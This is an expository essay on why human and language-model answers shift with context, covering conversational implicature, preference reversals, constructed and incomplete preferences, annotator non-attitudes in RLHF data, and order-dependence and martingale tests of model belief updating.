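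Participants seem to have understood the implication of the phrasing correctly but given it too much weight. A writer's phrasing may show what the writer takes for granted, but it is poor evidence about mathematical ability, and the report also described test scores from about seven million pupils, which showed no difference. In the participants' defence, the question didn't let them answer that there was no difference. When the other evidence is evenly balanced, even a very weak hint can decide a forced choice, and the same is true when researchers give language models forced choices.

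### When a second question asks for something new

Survey researchers have studied how one question changes the meaning of the next. They draw on the philosopher Paul Grice, who argued that people in conversation try to cooperate, partly by giving each other the information they need. Strack, Martin and Schwarz (1987), in *The context paradox in attitude surveys*, give the example of a man who is asked "How is your wife?" and then "And how is your family?" He will probably take "family" to mean his children, since he has just talked about his wife. If the first question had been about his work, "family" would include her. Linguists use the term "given-new contract" for the assumption that a questioner wants information they don't yet have.

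Strack and colleagues used it to explain a puzzle in American surveys. In one survey, people said they were happier with life after a question about their marriage than after one about their finances, which seems natural because most were happy with their marriages. But in another survey, asking about marriage first reduced the share who were "very happy" with life from 52% to 38%, even though well over 60% described their marriages as very happy. Strack and colleagues suspected that people in the second survey left marriage out of their answer about life because they had already covered it.

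They tested this idea by asking 180 students how happy they were with their dating and how happy they were with life in general. The students were split evenly across three versions of the questionnaire:

| Version | Correlation between dating and life in general |
|---|---|
| Life in general first | 0.16 |
| Dating first, on the previous page | 0.55 |
| Dating first, with an introduction linking the two questions | 0.26 |

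A correlation of 0 means the answers have no linear relationship, and 1 means they rise together perfectly. Thinking about dating seems to have led students to give it more weight when they judged their lives, unless the introduction led them to treat the second question as a request for something new.

The drop from 0.55 to 0.26 is not conclusive, as chance would produce a gap that large about one time in 17. But Strack and colleagues found a clearer version of the same pattern when they asked another 180 students how often they went on dates. The correlations with general happiness were −0.12, 0.66 and 0.15. In a small third experiment, 40 German students rated their happiness and their satisfaction with life. The correlation was 0.91 without an introduction and 0.59 when an introduction presented the two as aspects of well-being. Students who saw the introduction apparently looked for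 a difference between the two words because they assumed nobody would ask the same thing twice.

Average happiness did not change significantly in any of these experiments, so a researcher who compared only the averages would have seen no order effect, even though the students seem to have understood the question differently. Counterbalancing wouldn't solve this problem either, because with the linking introduction it would average answers about life as a whole with answers about life apart from dating. The result might not describe anything the students had in mind.

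Repeating a question can also change its meaning. Schwarz (1993), in *Judgment in a Social Context*, applies this idea to a task by the developmental psychologist Jean Piaget. An adult shows a child two equal rows of counters and asks whether they have the same number. The adult then spreads out one row and asks again. Young children often change their answer, which Piaget took as a sign that they don't understand number. But a child might reason that an adult who repeats a question wants a different answer.

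Chatbot users often create similar situations. If a model recommends the wagon and the user then asks, "And which car would you recommend?", the model may reasonably name a second car. If the user repeats the question, that suggests dissatisfaction with the first answer. A researcher who asks a model many similar questions in one conversation can therefore mistake a response to these signals for a change in preference. Asking each question in a new conversation avoids the problem.

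In the car example, it was hard to see what a model could learn about its own preferences from an earlier question. This research also suggests that the model could learn what the later question means. Suppose a researcher asks a model which of two charities it would rather support. The model might take this as a question about effectiveness if they had just discussed the cost of saving a life, or about community ties if they had just discussed local history. Its answers could differ even if its view of the charities stayed the same. This explanation works best for vague questions and is much weaker when the researcher describes both options fully and states the standard for comparing them.

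### Where the explanation runs out

Leakage explains attribute framing better than it explains risky-choice framing, in which people choose between a certain outcome and a gamble. In Tversky and Kahneman's disease problem, for example, the researcher describes both options by the lives saved or both by the deaths. For leakage to explain people's choices, the wording would have to convey information that favours one option, and it isn't obvious what that could be.

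In a preliminary experiment by Sher and McKenzie, participants read full descriptions of both programmes, chose one and then described both for a committee. Of those who preferred the certain programme, 81% described its outcome in terms of lives saved, compared with 48% of those who preferred the gamble. A listener who initially thought the two preferences equally likely should be 63% confident that a speaker who describes the certain outcome in terms of lives saved prefers the certain programme, and 27% confident if the speaker describes that outcome in terms of deaths. However, participants usually described the gamble in terms of both lives saved and deaths, whichever programme they preferred. The experiment therefore doesn't show what a speaker reveals by describing both programmes only in terms of lives saved, as in the original problem. McKenzie and colleagues wrote in 2025 that researchers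 had still not established a leakage explanation for this kind of framing.

Other researchers think the two versions of the disease problem are not equivalent. The statement that 200 people will be saved doesn't mention the other 400, and some readers may take it to mean that at least 200 will be saved. When Anton Kühberger spelled out what would happen to everyone, the framing effect disappeared. McKenzie and colleagues doubt that this is the whole explanation, because similar effects occur with gambles for money, where "at least" is not a plausible reading.

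With enough imagination, one can find something that almost any change of context might have conveyed, but that doesn't mean anyone inferred it. In an experiment by McKenzie and colleagues, 45% of participants gave different ratings to ground beef described as "85% lean" and as "15% fat". The researchers then showed them both descriptions together and explained that only the wording differed, but just 15% of participants changed their ratings. Some may have imagined two different sellers, in which case each wording could still be a clue. But if people had used the wording only to judge how fatty one product was, more of them should have settled on a single rating after seeing both descriptions.

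Even when context carries real evidence, a model should change its answer only as much as that evidence warrants. In the moral choices that Wasson and colleagues collected, swapping two sentences sometimes changed which wrong a model called worse. The order could be evidence if people tend to mention the worse wrong first. Suppose they do so 60% of the time, and the model is 90% confident that a physical harm is worse than an act of disloyalty. Even if the model treats the writer's opinion as a perfect guide to the truth, its confidence should fall only to 86% when the harm is listed second and rise to 93% when it is listed first. The order alone should reverse the verdict only if writers put the worse wrong first more than 90% of the time.

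## The view that preferences are constructed when they are asked for

Many psychologists think people often work out what they prefer only when someone asks, using whatever considerations the question brings to mind. A preference formed this way is called a constructed preference, as opposed to one retrieved from an existing ranking. The explanation from information assumes instead that people and models already have settled aims, and that context only changes their beliefs about how to meet them.

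### From two bets to a general theory

The idea came out of research on gambling, as the psychologist Paul Slovic recounts in *The Construction of Preference* (1995). In 1968 he and Sarah Lichtenstein noticed that people relied mainly on the chances of winning and losing when they chose between gambles, but mainly on the sums of money when they put a price on one. They reasoned that it should be possible to design two gambles so that people would choose one and put a higher price on the other. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, confirmed this in three experiments, and they later found the same thing among gamblers in a Las Vegas casino. One pair of bets at the casino was:

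- a safe bet, with an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1 in 12 chance of losing 24
- a long shot, with a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10 in 12 chance of losing 5

Each bet was worth nine chips on average, or $2.25. The gamblers chose the two bets about equally often, but they asked a higher price for the long shot about 88% of the time. Even among those who had chosen the safe bet, 87% asked more for the long shot. These reversals violate procedure invariance, the principle that different ways of asking for a preference should produce the same ranking.

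Carelessness doesn't seem to explain these preference reversals. Lichtenstein and Slovic interviewed a student who three times chose a near-certain 400 points over an 11 in 36 chance of 1,600. He also priced each bet three times, bidding 400 every time for the bet he had chosen and 500, 650 and 550 for the one he had turned down. When Lichtenstein asked if he was satisfied with his bids and choices, he said he was. A researcher who had repeated only the choices or only the pricing would have concluded that his preference was stable.

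In 1979 the economists David Grether and Charles Plott set out to discredit these findings. They designed their experiments to address thirteen possible objections, including that people behave oddly around psychologists, but the reversals persisted. A 1990 study by Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman found that only 10% of reversals came from intransitive preferences. The rest arose because choosing and pricing gave different results, mostly with people pricing the long shot so high that they would rather have had that amount in cash. Slovic's explanation is that people start from the amount they could win, since it is also in dollars, and don't lower it enough when setting a price. When the prizes were non-monetary, such as a restaurant dinner or a cinema pass, reversals fell from 41% to 24%.

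It isn't always clear which procedure to trust, so we can't simply assume that people have a preference which their choices reveal and their prices distort. In another experiment that Slovic describes, 67% of people chose a road safety programme that saved more lives over one that cost less per life saved. Other people had to fill in a missing figure, such as the cost of one programme, to make the two equally attractive. Only 4% of their answers implied a preference for the programme that saved more lives. Choosing seems to make people focus on the most important consideration, while filling in a figure seems to make them think about trade-offs, and neither is obviously a mistake.

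In the early 1990s, John Payne, James Bettman and Eric Johnson built a broader account from findings like these. They describe people as adaptive decision makers who pick a strategy to suit the task instead of reading their preferences off a master list. Someone might go by the most important feature, ignore whatever the options have in common, or look for a way of seeing the problem that makes one option clearly better. Time pressure, complexity and the form of the question all affect the strategy, and so the answer. Slovic limits this view to options that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, such as jobs, homes and surgical treatments, so a choice between tea and coffee may not require any construction.

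Slovic also quotes a joke about three baseball umpires. The first calls pitches as he sees them, the second calls them as they are, and the third says, "They ain't nothing till I call them." The third umpire represents the view that preferences are constructed. If that view is right, a survey of how much people value a wetland doesn't uncover an existing figure. Slovic and two colleagues therefore wanted the designers of such surveys to think of themselves as architects rather than archaeologists.

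### Arbitrary prices that fit together

Even if people make up their preferences as they go along, they usually seem consistent. Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, in *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003), suggest that this is because people keep their later answers in line with their first, which can be almost arbitrary.

In their first experiment, 55 business students looked at six products, including wine, chocolates and a cordless keyboard, and said whether they would buy each one for a number of dollars equal to the last two digits of their Social Security number. They then gave the most they would pay for each, knowing that they might have to buy one of the products. The fifth of students with the highest numbers offered an average of $56 for the keyboard, and the fifth with the lowest offered $16. Yet over 95% of students valued the keyboard more than a cordless trackball. They seemed to know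 which product was better, but not how much either was worth to them.

In another experiment, 90 students listened to an unpleasant noise and then named the lowest payment they would accept to hear it again. They had first considered a hypothetical offer based on the first three digits of their Social Security numbers. Those with numbers above the median asked for $5.76 on average, and the others asked for $3.55. The order in which they priced noises of different lengths also mattered:

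| Length of noise | Average price, shortest noise first | Average price, longest noise first |
|---|---|---|
| 100 seconds | $3.78 | $2.01 |
| 300 seconds | $5.56 | $3.65 |
| 600 seconds | $7.15 | $5.16 |

Both groups sensibly asked for more money to hear a longer noise. But students who started with the shortest noise asked for more money to hear 300 seconds of it than the other students asked for 600. A researcher who saw only one group's answers would think that the students knew how much their discomfort was worth.

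Ariely and colleagues suggest that people start with a range of acceptable prices. Suppose someone would pay between $5 and $30 for an ordinary bottle of wine and between $10 and $50 for a rare one. If a seller offers the ordinary bottle for $25, either answer is reasonable, but someone who says yes is committed to paying at least $25 for the rare bottle. The first answer becomes a precedent, and someone who remembered every precedent would never violate transitivity, even if they started without a ranking.

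The previous section's account would suggest that the students took the first price as information, though a student's own Social Security number is a poor source of information about a keyboard. A further experiment tested this explanation more directly, using three different noises, each with its own hypothetical offer. Some students saw offers of 10, 50 and then 90 cents, and others saw them in reverse. By the third noise, both groups had seen the same three offers, so students who treated them all as evidence should have asked for similar amounts or, if anything, been influenced most by the offer for the third noise. But those who had started with 10 cents asked for 45 cents on average, while those who had started with 90 cents asked for 63, so the first offer had the greater influence even though it was for a different noise.

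The arbitrariness seems to be limited to exchange rates, such as how much money a minute of noise is worth. When students ranked the noise against other annoyances, such as missing a bus or buying spoiled milk, the first price made no detectable difference. Exchange rates that don't involve money are also affected. People who first considered one minute of noise as an alternative to a drink of vinegar and Gatorade later put up with an average of 82 seconds of noise to avoid the drink, compared with 162 seconds for those who first considered three minutes.

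Later studies raise doubts about the size of these effects. *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments* (Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis) found very weak effects for ordinary goods and none for lotteries. *One swallow doesn't make a summer* (Maniadis, Tufano and List) reported another attempt to replicate the results and urged caution about striking first findings. *Forthcoming in the American Economic Review* (Uri, Joe and Leif, 2013), a post on the blog Data Colada, replied that the data from this second attempt agreed with the original and had been misread. An arbitrary number may affect prices much less than the keyboard figures suggest. The case for constructed preferences doesn't depend on those figures, because the reversals between choosing and pricing survived repeated attempts by sceptical economists to remove them.

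### Preferences that people discover

The main rival view, which economists call the discovered preference hypothesis, is that people have preferences before anyone asks but need experience to find out what they are or how to express them. On this view, a gambler who has never priced a long shot might name an unreasonable price and still have a sound preference. Slovic reports some evidence for this view. Two teams of researchers eventually eliminated preference reversals by using markets with repeated trades, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency.

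But the penalties may only have taught people to be consistent, which they could do by constructing a preference and sticking to it. If experience reveals an existing value, people who start from different arbitrary prices should end up at about the same price. Ariely and colleagues tested this by having 53 students bid against one another in small groups for the chance to be paid to hear the noise. Over nine rounds, the bids within each group moved closer together, but groups that had first considered an offer of $1 did not converge with groups that had first considered 10 cents. Winners earned an average of 59 cents per noise in the $1 groups and 8 cents in the 10-cent groups. The experiment was short, though, and years of buying wine might have a different effect.

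*Constructing Stable Preferences* (Hoeffler and Ariely, 1999) reports that most researchers take a position between the two extremes, in which people construct preferences when they are new to something. In three studies in *Tom Sawyer and the Construction of Value*, by Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, some people had no settled sense of whether an experience was good or bad even after sampling it. People often seem to know in advance that one product is better than a similar one, but not how much of one good thing they would give up for another.

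Training could form a language model's preferences much as experience forms a person's. A model could then start a conversation with firm preferences between some outcomes and none between others. A stable answer about physical harm in an experiment, for example, is little evidence about whether the model trades off honesty against kindness at a fixed rate.

### When neither option is better

A person with no fixed exchange rate between attributes has incomplete preferences, meaning they do not rank some pairs of options. McKenzie and colleagues use this idea to argue that many framing effects are not errors. They describe someone choosing between items with two attributes who thinks the first counts between two and three times as much as the second but has no more precise view.

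Let *w* be the weight on the first attribute, so that an item with scores (*x*, *y*) is worth *wx* + *y*. Now compare (5, 5) with two other items:

- (5, 5) is worth *w* − 1 more than (4, 6). This is positive for every weight between 2 and 3, so (5, 5) is better.
- (5, 5) is worth *w* − 2.5 more than (4, 7.5). This is −0.5 if *w* is 2 and +0.5 if *w* is 3, so the person's values don't rank the two items.

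As with the pyramids and the panda, (4, 7.8) is still unranked against (5, 5) despite the small improvement. McKenzie and colleagues argue that no rule of rationality requires people to define their values precisely enough to rule out such cases. Someone might value a hat at between $10 and $20 without having an exact price above which they would no longer buy it.

Suppose this person chooses (5, 5) when a question emphasises the first attribute and (4, 7.5) when it emphasises the second. Their choice depends on the framing, but neither option is worse by their own standards. The argument for description invariance assumed that one option must be better, so it fails here even when the two frames convey the same information. Some reversals are still mistakes when preferences are incomplete. If a new frame led this person to choose (4, 6) over (5, 5), they would be choosing the worse option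 at every weight between 2 and 3.

Possible evidence that people's preferences have such gaps comes from the endowment effect, which is people's tendency to ask more for something they own than they would pay to get it. Sher and colleagues (2025), in *Choices Without Preferences*, think the gaps help to explain this effect, which psychologists usually explain by saying that people hate losses. In an experiment in the paper's supplement, students who imagined owning a university mug would sell it for about $11.23, and students who imagined buying it would pay up to $7.02. Two other groups owned nothing and chose between the mug and some money. On average, one group said they would take the money if it was more than $9.50, and the other said they would take the mug if the money was less than $7.36.

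If the students had known exactly what a mug was worth to them, those last two figures should have matched. The gap of about $2 can't come from a dislike of giving up the mug, because neither group owned one. Sher and colleagues think that people are reluctant to commit themselves when their values don't determine a choice, and that this reluctance also keeps owners from selling.

Forced choices hide this kind of reluctance. Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues, in *Choice, deferral, and consistency*, had people choose between real goods and let some of them pay a small cost to put off the decision. When those people did choose, their choices were generally more consistent than those of people who had to choose every time. A model with incomplete preferences explained their behaviour better than the standard model of rational choice. Halevy, Walker-Jones and Zrill (2025), in *Difficult Decisions*,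 also found choices under uncertainty that even flexible theories of complete preferences often couldn't explain. Researchers mostly give language models forced choices, so some of the inconsistency they find could arise because the models have no way to decline.

Philosophers have not settled whether rational preferences may be incomplete. In *Of marbles and matchsticks* (2024), Lederman presents a puzzle about how someone with incomplete preferences should choose under uncertainty. He develops a new theory in response, but also asks whether the puzzle shows that rationality requires completeness.

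### Vague values and values in conflict

The person choosing between (5, 5) and (4, 7.5) has imprecise values. Nothing they care about favours one item over the other, so they may as well toss a coin. McKenzie and colleagues distinguish this from a conflict of values, in which someone accepts two ways of evaluating the options that favour different choices, and has no principle for deciding between them. Their example is Jean-Paul Sartre's student, who was torn between leaving France to fight the Nazis and staying to look after his mother. He had a clear reason for each, as a citizen and as a son, so a coin toss would be a strange way for him to decide.

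The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez argues that someone in this position should deliberately look at the problem from each point of view and think critically about how the two are alike and how they differ. If the conflict remains, a description that emphasizes one point of view may reasonably lead to a different choice. On this account, being able to switch perspectives is part of being rational, and a person who never responded to framing might be ignoring part of the problem.

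McKenzie and colleagues are cautious about how widely Bermúdez's account applies. He applies it to self-control, fairness and cooperation, not to simple choices such as the disease problem. McKenzie and colleagues gave people a version of that problem in both frames, and 71% chose the certain programme when the question described lives saved, compared with 55% when it described deaths. About 20% changed their choice between the frames. Most of these people could have been inconsistent, since a frame can change an answer without prompting anyone to think carefully about competing values.

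The difference matters for language models because a conflict of values should produce evidence that vagueness does not. Suppose a model recommends reporting a colleague's mistake after a discussion of honesty, and keeping quiet after a discussion of loyalty. If its values conflict, it should be able to argue for the other side in each conversation and explain why the choice is hard. Even then, a fluent explanation would be weak evidence, because a model could write one for either recommendation even if it didn't reflect how the model chose.

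### How two reasonable trades can add up to a loss

Someone with incomplete preferences may choose either of two options they haven't ranked, but a series of such choices can leave them worse off by their own standards. Suppose option A is (4, 7.5), option A+ is (4, 7.8) and option B is (5, 5). They prefer A+ to A but don't rank B against either. If they own A+, they may swap it for B, since B is no worse, and then swap B for A for the same reason. Each trade was permissible, but they have gone from A+ to A. This is a version of the money pump that exploits gaps in a ranking instead of a cycle.

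The person can avoid the loss by remembering the first trade. Giving up A+ for B makes sense only if the first attribute counts at least 2.8 times as much as the second. If the person treats that trade as a precedent, their range of weights narrows from 2–3 to 2.8–3, and B is better than A at any weight in that range. So they should refuse the second trade, of B for A, even though they could have chosen A over B if that choice had come first.

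This history effect is rational because the agent could incur a loss by ignoring its earlier choice, even though nobody has learned anything new about the options. In the previous section, by contrast, earlier turns mattered because they conveyed information.

Another solution is to keep what one has unless the new option is definitely better. Mandler (2025), in *The Rationality of Choice*, argues that agents with incomplete or intransitive preferences can protect themselves by following this rule. Someone who follows it keeps A+ and needs no memory of past trades. Sher and colleagues therefore have a reason to see a preference for the status quo as sensible. They separate preference theory, which concerns what an agent values, from implementation theory, which concerns how the agent should act when its values don't decide the matter.

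In computer simulations comparing three policies, each trader held two goods with two attributes each. It definitely preferred one good to another only if the first was at least as good on both attributes and better on one. Over 50 rounds, it received random offers to swap one of its goods. When its preferences didn't decide the matter, the trader's policy was to choose at random, to keep what it had, or to follow the precedents set by its earlier choices and choose at random if there were none.

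With perfect memory, traders who followed precedents often ended up with definitely better goods than those who chose at random, and never with worse ones. They did definitely better than traders who kept the status quo in only 0.34% of runs, and never did worse.

Status quo traders sometimes did better than precedent-followers once each precedent had a 1% chance of being forgotten in every round. At 10%, their advantage was much larger, and precedent-followers beat random choosers by less. A precedent from the first round would have about a 60% chance of lasting to the end at the 1% rate, and less than a 1% chance at the 10% rate.

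### A model that forgets between conversations

A language model can follow its earlier choices as precedents within a conversation. Unless the product has a memory feature, it loses them all at once when the conversation ends, rather than gradually as in the simulations.

A company might use a model to trade on its behalf, with a new conversation for each offer. If the model accepts trades between options it doesn't rank half the time, it has a one in four chance of swapping A+ for B and then B for A. The company would be worse off, although no single conversation contains a mistake. If both offers were in the same conversation, the model could refuse the second trade, provided it used the history well.

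The model could also avoid the loss without any memory by keeping the status quo, since an offer to swap B for A implies that the company has B. But if a researcher asks which of two outcomes is better, there is no status quo to keep. The model could then use a fixed rule, such as always giving the first attribute 2.6 times the weight of the second. This would make its choices consistent across conversations, but the rule would be arbitrary, and an observer couldn't tell it apart from a precise preference.

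Shifting answers across conversations are therefore less worrying when each answer stands alone. If a model ranks neither A nor B above the other, picking A in one experiment and B in another causes no loss. The same shifts cause losses when a model acts as an agent whose decisions build on one another. Goldstein's distinction between the agent of the model and the agent of the context is useful here, because an agent of the context can follow precedents that are unavailable to the agent of the model.

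The constructed view suggests that when a model is consistent only within a conversation, it may be fitting its later answers to its first ones. GPT-OSS-120B's forecasts became almost coherent when Andrews and Sarkar put all their questions in one prompt. The single prompt may have let the model express its real estimates more accurately, or the model may have behaved like the students who priced noises, whose prices were orderly once they had named a first, largely arbitrary one. To tell these explanations apart, a researcher would have to run many conversations with different openings and check whether the later answers cluster around the same values or only agree with whatever came first. Adults have a large stock of precedents because they carry them from one day to the next, whereas a model starts each conversation with only what training left in its weights.

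### Answers with no preference behind them

Not every unstable answer reflects a constructed preference. In the 1960s the political scientist Philip Converse found that many people's answers to the same political questions, asked months apart, were only weakly related. He concluded that many of them had no opinion but answered anyway. Researchers call such answers non-attitudes.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, apply this idea to the people whose ratings help to train language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, annotators rate or compare a model's replies, and training makes highly rated kinds of reply more likely. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that the method assumes the annotators have preferences to report. They separate genuine preferences from three other sources of a rating:

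- A non-attitude, where the annotator has no preference but has to answer. One annotator rated the same friendly reply to "Hello" as 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions.
- A constructed preference, where the annotator weighs real considerations but the result depends on which come to mind. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. The annotator may have seen it as balanced the first time and evasive the second.
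- A measurement artefact, where the rating reflects a fault in the procedure or a misunderstanding of the task. A third gave 47 and then 1 to a reply that only repeated the user's message, probably because they hadn't read it properly the first time.

These examples come from 44 cases in the PRISM dataset in which an annotator rated the same exchange more than once and gave scores at least 15 points apart. Ghafouri and colleagues classed 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as artefacts and 1 as a genuine but unsettled preference. The proportions depend heavily on the researchers' judgement, because they separated non-attitudes from constructed preferences by asking whether the content gave anyone a reason to have a preference. The proportions also apply only to inconsistent ratings, so they don't mean that most ratings in the dataset are meaningless.

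Wording could affect ratings as much as time did. In a second dataset, one annotator gave a harm rating of 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls, and 0 to nearly the same request in different technical language. Ghafouri and colleagues class this as a constructed preference, but the annotator may not have understood the second request. For pairs of requests that the researchers considered equivalent, 16.7% of the ratings differed by more than 30 points.

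Such inconsistency doesn't simply average out. Less consistent annotators rated content as about 13 points less harmful than the others did, and removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of requests. A model trained on ratings like these could pick up the annotators' sensitivity to wording along with their values. Ghafouri and colleagues have not yet shown that filtering the ratings produces a better model.

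The same categories are useful for models' answers. A model forced to choose between two equally good greetings will still output one of them, and that choice need not reflect any preference. If its verdict on a moral dilemma follows whichever value the user has just discussed, the model may have constructed a preference. If it picks the first option whatever the options are, its answer is an artefact of the procedure, which counterbalancing can reveal. In principle, researchers can check models the same way they check annotators, by repeating the question, rewording it, reversing the order of the options, and seeing whether the answers predict behaviour in other tasks.

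Repetition is a much weaker test for models, however. When a person gives the same rating months later, something about them has probably stayed the same. A model gets the same input each time, so if the software always picks the most probable token, the model will normally repeat its answer whether or not it has a preference. A model could pass this test by always choosing the first option. Rewording the question or reordering the options is more informative because it changes the input.

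The human explanations for non-attitudes don't easily apply to models either. People may invent an opinion to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant, and far fewer do so when a survey includes "I don't know". Researchers can offer models a similar option, but developers may have trained a model to avoid expressing opinions, so it might answer "no preference" even when its other choices consistently favour one side.

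## What would count as irrational context dependence

A model's answer can change with context for legitimate reasons. The model may have learned something from the conversation, it may be sticking to an earlier choice, or its values may not rank the options, in which case either answer is permissible. Calling a change irrational requires ruling out all three explanations, and no single test does that. Most available tests concern beliefs, such as how likely a station wagon is to suit a buyer. They apply to preferences only to the extent that the preferences depend on such beliefs.

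### The same evidence in either order

In *Commutativity or Holism?*, Weisberg imagines an investigator who finds a murder weapon in the maid's room and hears testimony about her alibi. The investigator should end up with the same guarded suspicion whichever comes first. Philosophers call this independence from order commutativity, and updating by Bayes' rule has it.

Suppose the investigator starts at even odds that the maid is guilty. The weapon is three times as likely to turn up in her room if she is guilty as if she is innocent, so its likelihood ratio is 3. The testimony is half as likely if she is guilty, so its ratio is 1/2. Under Bayes' rule, each ratio multiplies the odds:

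- With the weapon first, the odds go from 1 to 3 and then to 1.5, so the investigator's confidence goes from 50% to 75% to 60%.
- With the alibi first, the odds go from 1 to 0.5 and then to 1.5, so the confidence goes from 50% to 33% to 60%.

The order affects what the investigator thinks along the way but not at the end. An experimenter should therefore compare only the answers a model gives after it has seen both items.

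The two items don't have to be independent. Suppose a magazine praises the wagon and a blog copies the review. The first one a buyer reads might multiply the odds by 3, and the second would then leave them unchanged because it adds no new information. Each review has a larger effect when it comes first, but the odds triple in either order.

Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, applied this test to biology. They gave models ten short experimental results and a hypothesis, such as that a certain drug makes a certain gene less active in a line of cancer cells. One result strongly supported the hypothesis and the other nine were neutral filler. They put the strong result first, fourth, seventh or tenth, kept the filler in the same order, and asked how likely the hypothesis was. Moving the strong result to the front lowered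 Claude Opus 5's odds by about 6%, enough to lower a forecast from 50% to 48.5%.

Changing an answer because the same evidence appears in a different order is an error when the order is irrelevant, but it may add little to the model's loss. *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization* (Chlon, Khamis and colleagues, 2025) splits the expected loss from using a single order into the loss the model would have if it averaged its predictions over all orders and the extra loss from not averaging. If both are small, a model can predict almost as well as a perfect Bayesian and still give slightly different answers in different orders.

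### When order may matter

A driver who sees a traffic light turn from red to green should draw a different conclusion from one who sees it turn from green to red. Weisberg uses this example to show that commutativity has limits. The light changed between the two observations, so their order is part of the evidence.

The order of sentences can also affect their meaning. Jacobs (2018), in *The Mathematics of Changing one's Mind*, compares "Alice is pregnant; Bob visits Alice" with the same two sentences reversed. Many readers of the reversed version will suspect that Bob is the father, because they assume the sentences describe events in order. Order is also informative if the speaker chose it for a reason, as with the buyer who asks about crash tests first. A fair test for irrational order dependence needs items that mean the same thing in any position, such as dated laboratory results.

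A further exception comes from a rule for uncertain evidence that the philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed. Jacobs illustrates it with a disease that 1% of people have. The test for it comes out positive for 90% of people with the disease and 5% of people without it, so a positive result raises the probability of disease to about 15%, and a negative one lowers it to about 0.1%. Now suppose a doctor reads the result in poor light and is only 80% sure it was positive. Under Jeffrey's rule, the doctor takes a weighted average:

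P(disease) = 0.8 × 15% + 0.2 × 0.1% ≈ 12%

If the doctor looks again and is now 60% sure, the same formula gives 9%. If the doctor had been 60% sure first and 80% sure second, the result would have been 12%. The later figure "overwrites" the earlier one (*Uncertain Evidence in Probabilistic Models and Stochastic Simulators*, 2022).

The computer scientist Judea Pearl proposed a different method, which treats being 80% sure as evidence with a strength of 4 to 1. The doctor combines this with what they already knew, including that only about 6% of tests come out positive, and gets a 3% probability of disease. Several pieces of evidence of this kind give the same final answer in any order.

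Jacobs suggests using Jeffrey's rule for corrections and Pearl's method for additional evidence. A user who gives a budget of $20,000 and later says $30,000 has corrected the figure, so a model should use the later one. But if two of the user's friends disagree about the wagon, the model shouldn't discard one opinion just because the other came later.

The philosopher Marc Lange defended Jeffrey's rule against the charge that it makes order matter too much. In an example that Weisberg discusses, someone glances twice at a jellybean in dim light, and their confidence that it is red rises from 10% to 80% and then to 90%. The first glance multiplies the odds of red by 36 and the second by 2.25. If the same two glances came in the opposite order, confidence would go from 10% to 20% and then to 90%, the same end point. The apparent order effect comes from reversing the probabilities instead, which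 gives 10%, 90% and then 80%. That sequence requires different glances, because the second one lowers the person's confidence and so must have counted against red. An experimenter testing a model should therefore reverse the messages it receives, not the probabilities it gave after each one. *Commutativity, Normativity, and Holism* (Cassell, 2019) re-examines Lange's defence.

Weisberg also describes someone who sees a jellybean that looks red and then notices that the lamps are tinted red. Their final confidence that the jellybean is red should be the same as if they had noticed the lamps first. This is a demanding test for a model because one piece of information changes how much the other should count. If a user shares a crash report and then says it was fake, the report should have no more influence than if the user had said so first. Weisberg argues that the standard rules can't easily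 handle such cases. If the same experience always leads to the same update, the update doesn't account for the lamps, but if the update varies with what the person already believes, their final confidence can depend on the order.

### Changes of mind that an agent could have predicted

A model can pass the order test and still respond badly to context. For example, it might become more confident that the wagon suits a buyer no matter what the buyer asks next.

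As in the earlier example of a doctor's choice of wording, an agent's average expected later belief should equal the belief it has before hearing the message. Suppose a buyer thinks there is a 30% chance that a used car has a hidden fault. A mechanic gives a bad report on 80% of faulty cars and 10% of sound ones. The buyer should therefore expect a bad report with probability 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 31%. A bad report would raise the probability of a fault to 77%, and a good one would lower it to 8.7%. The average is:

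0.31 × 77.4% + 0.69 × 8.7% ≈ 30%

Mathematicians call a sequence with this property a martingale. A gambler's fortune in a fair game is another example. An agent that violates the condition can lose money. If the buyer is at 30% today but expects to be at 40% tomorrow on average, they might sell a bet that pays $100 if the fault exists for $30 today and expect to pay $40 to buy it back.

The average has to use the agent's own probabilities for the messages it might receive. If an experimenter secretly sends a model nothing but praise of the wagon, the experimenter can predict that the model's confidence will rise, but the model may have done nothing wrong. A single conversation can't show a violation, because any one message may legitimately change a belief a lot. The condition also applies only if the agent's aims stay the same, so it doesn't cover a preference that the agent forms only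 when asked.

Early tests used artificial tasks with simple probability distributions. The best known, *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (2024), reported violations. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, applied the test to ordinary multiple-choice questions. They had Llama-3.1-8B answer the same question many times in a row and read the probabilities of its answers directly. The model gains no new information about the world from its own answers, so its average probabilities should have stayed where they started. Instead, they drifted for about five answers and then levelled off. When the researchers began the list with five answers taken from separate runs, most of the drift disappeared.

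The request for a list may have caused some of this drift. The prompt included a sample list with a mix of letters, and the model may have varied its answers to match. Kim and colleagues also point out that steady averages are necessary but not sufficient for a martingale.

He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, looked for a more worrying pattern, in which a model's reasoning strengthens whatever it thought at the start. They tested six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, on forecasts, disputed opinions from the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, and decisions about whether to accept scientific papers. A separate model read each step of the reasoning and estimated how confident the writer was. He and colleagues then fitted a line:

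change in belief = *M* × earlier belief + constant

*M* should be about zero if a model's changes in confidence are unpredictable. If *M* is 0.1 and a model starts out 20 points more confident in one claim than in another, its confidence in the first claim will tend to rise by 2 points more than its confidence in the second at each step. *M* was positive in 51 of the 54 combinations of model, instructions and subject in which a single model reasoned step by step. It averaged 0.037 for forecasts and 0.103 for the Reddit opinions. Higher values of *M* were associated with less accurate forecasts.

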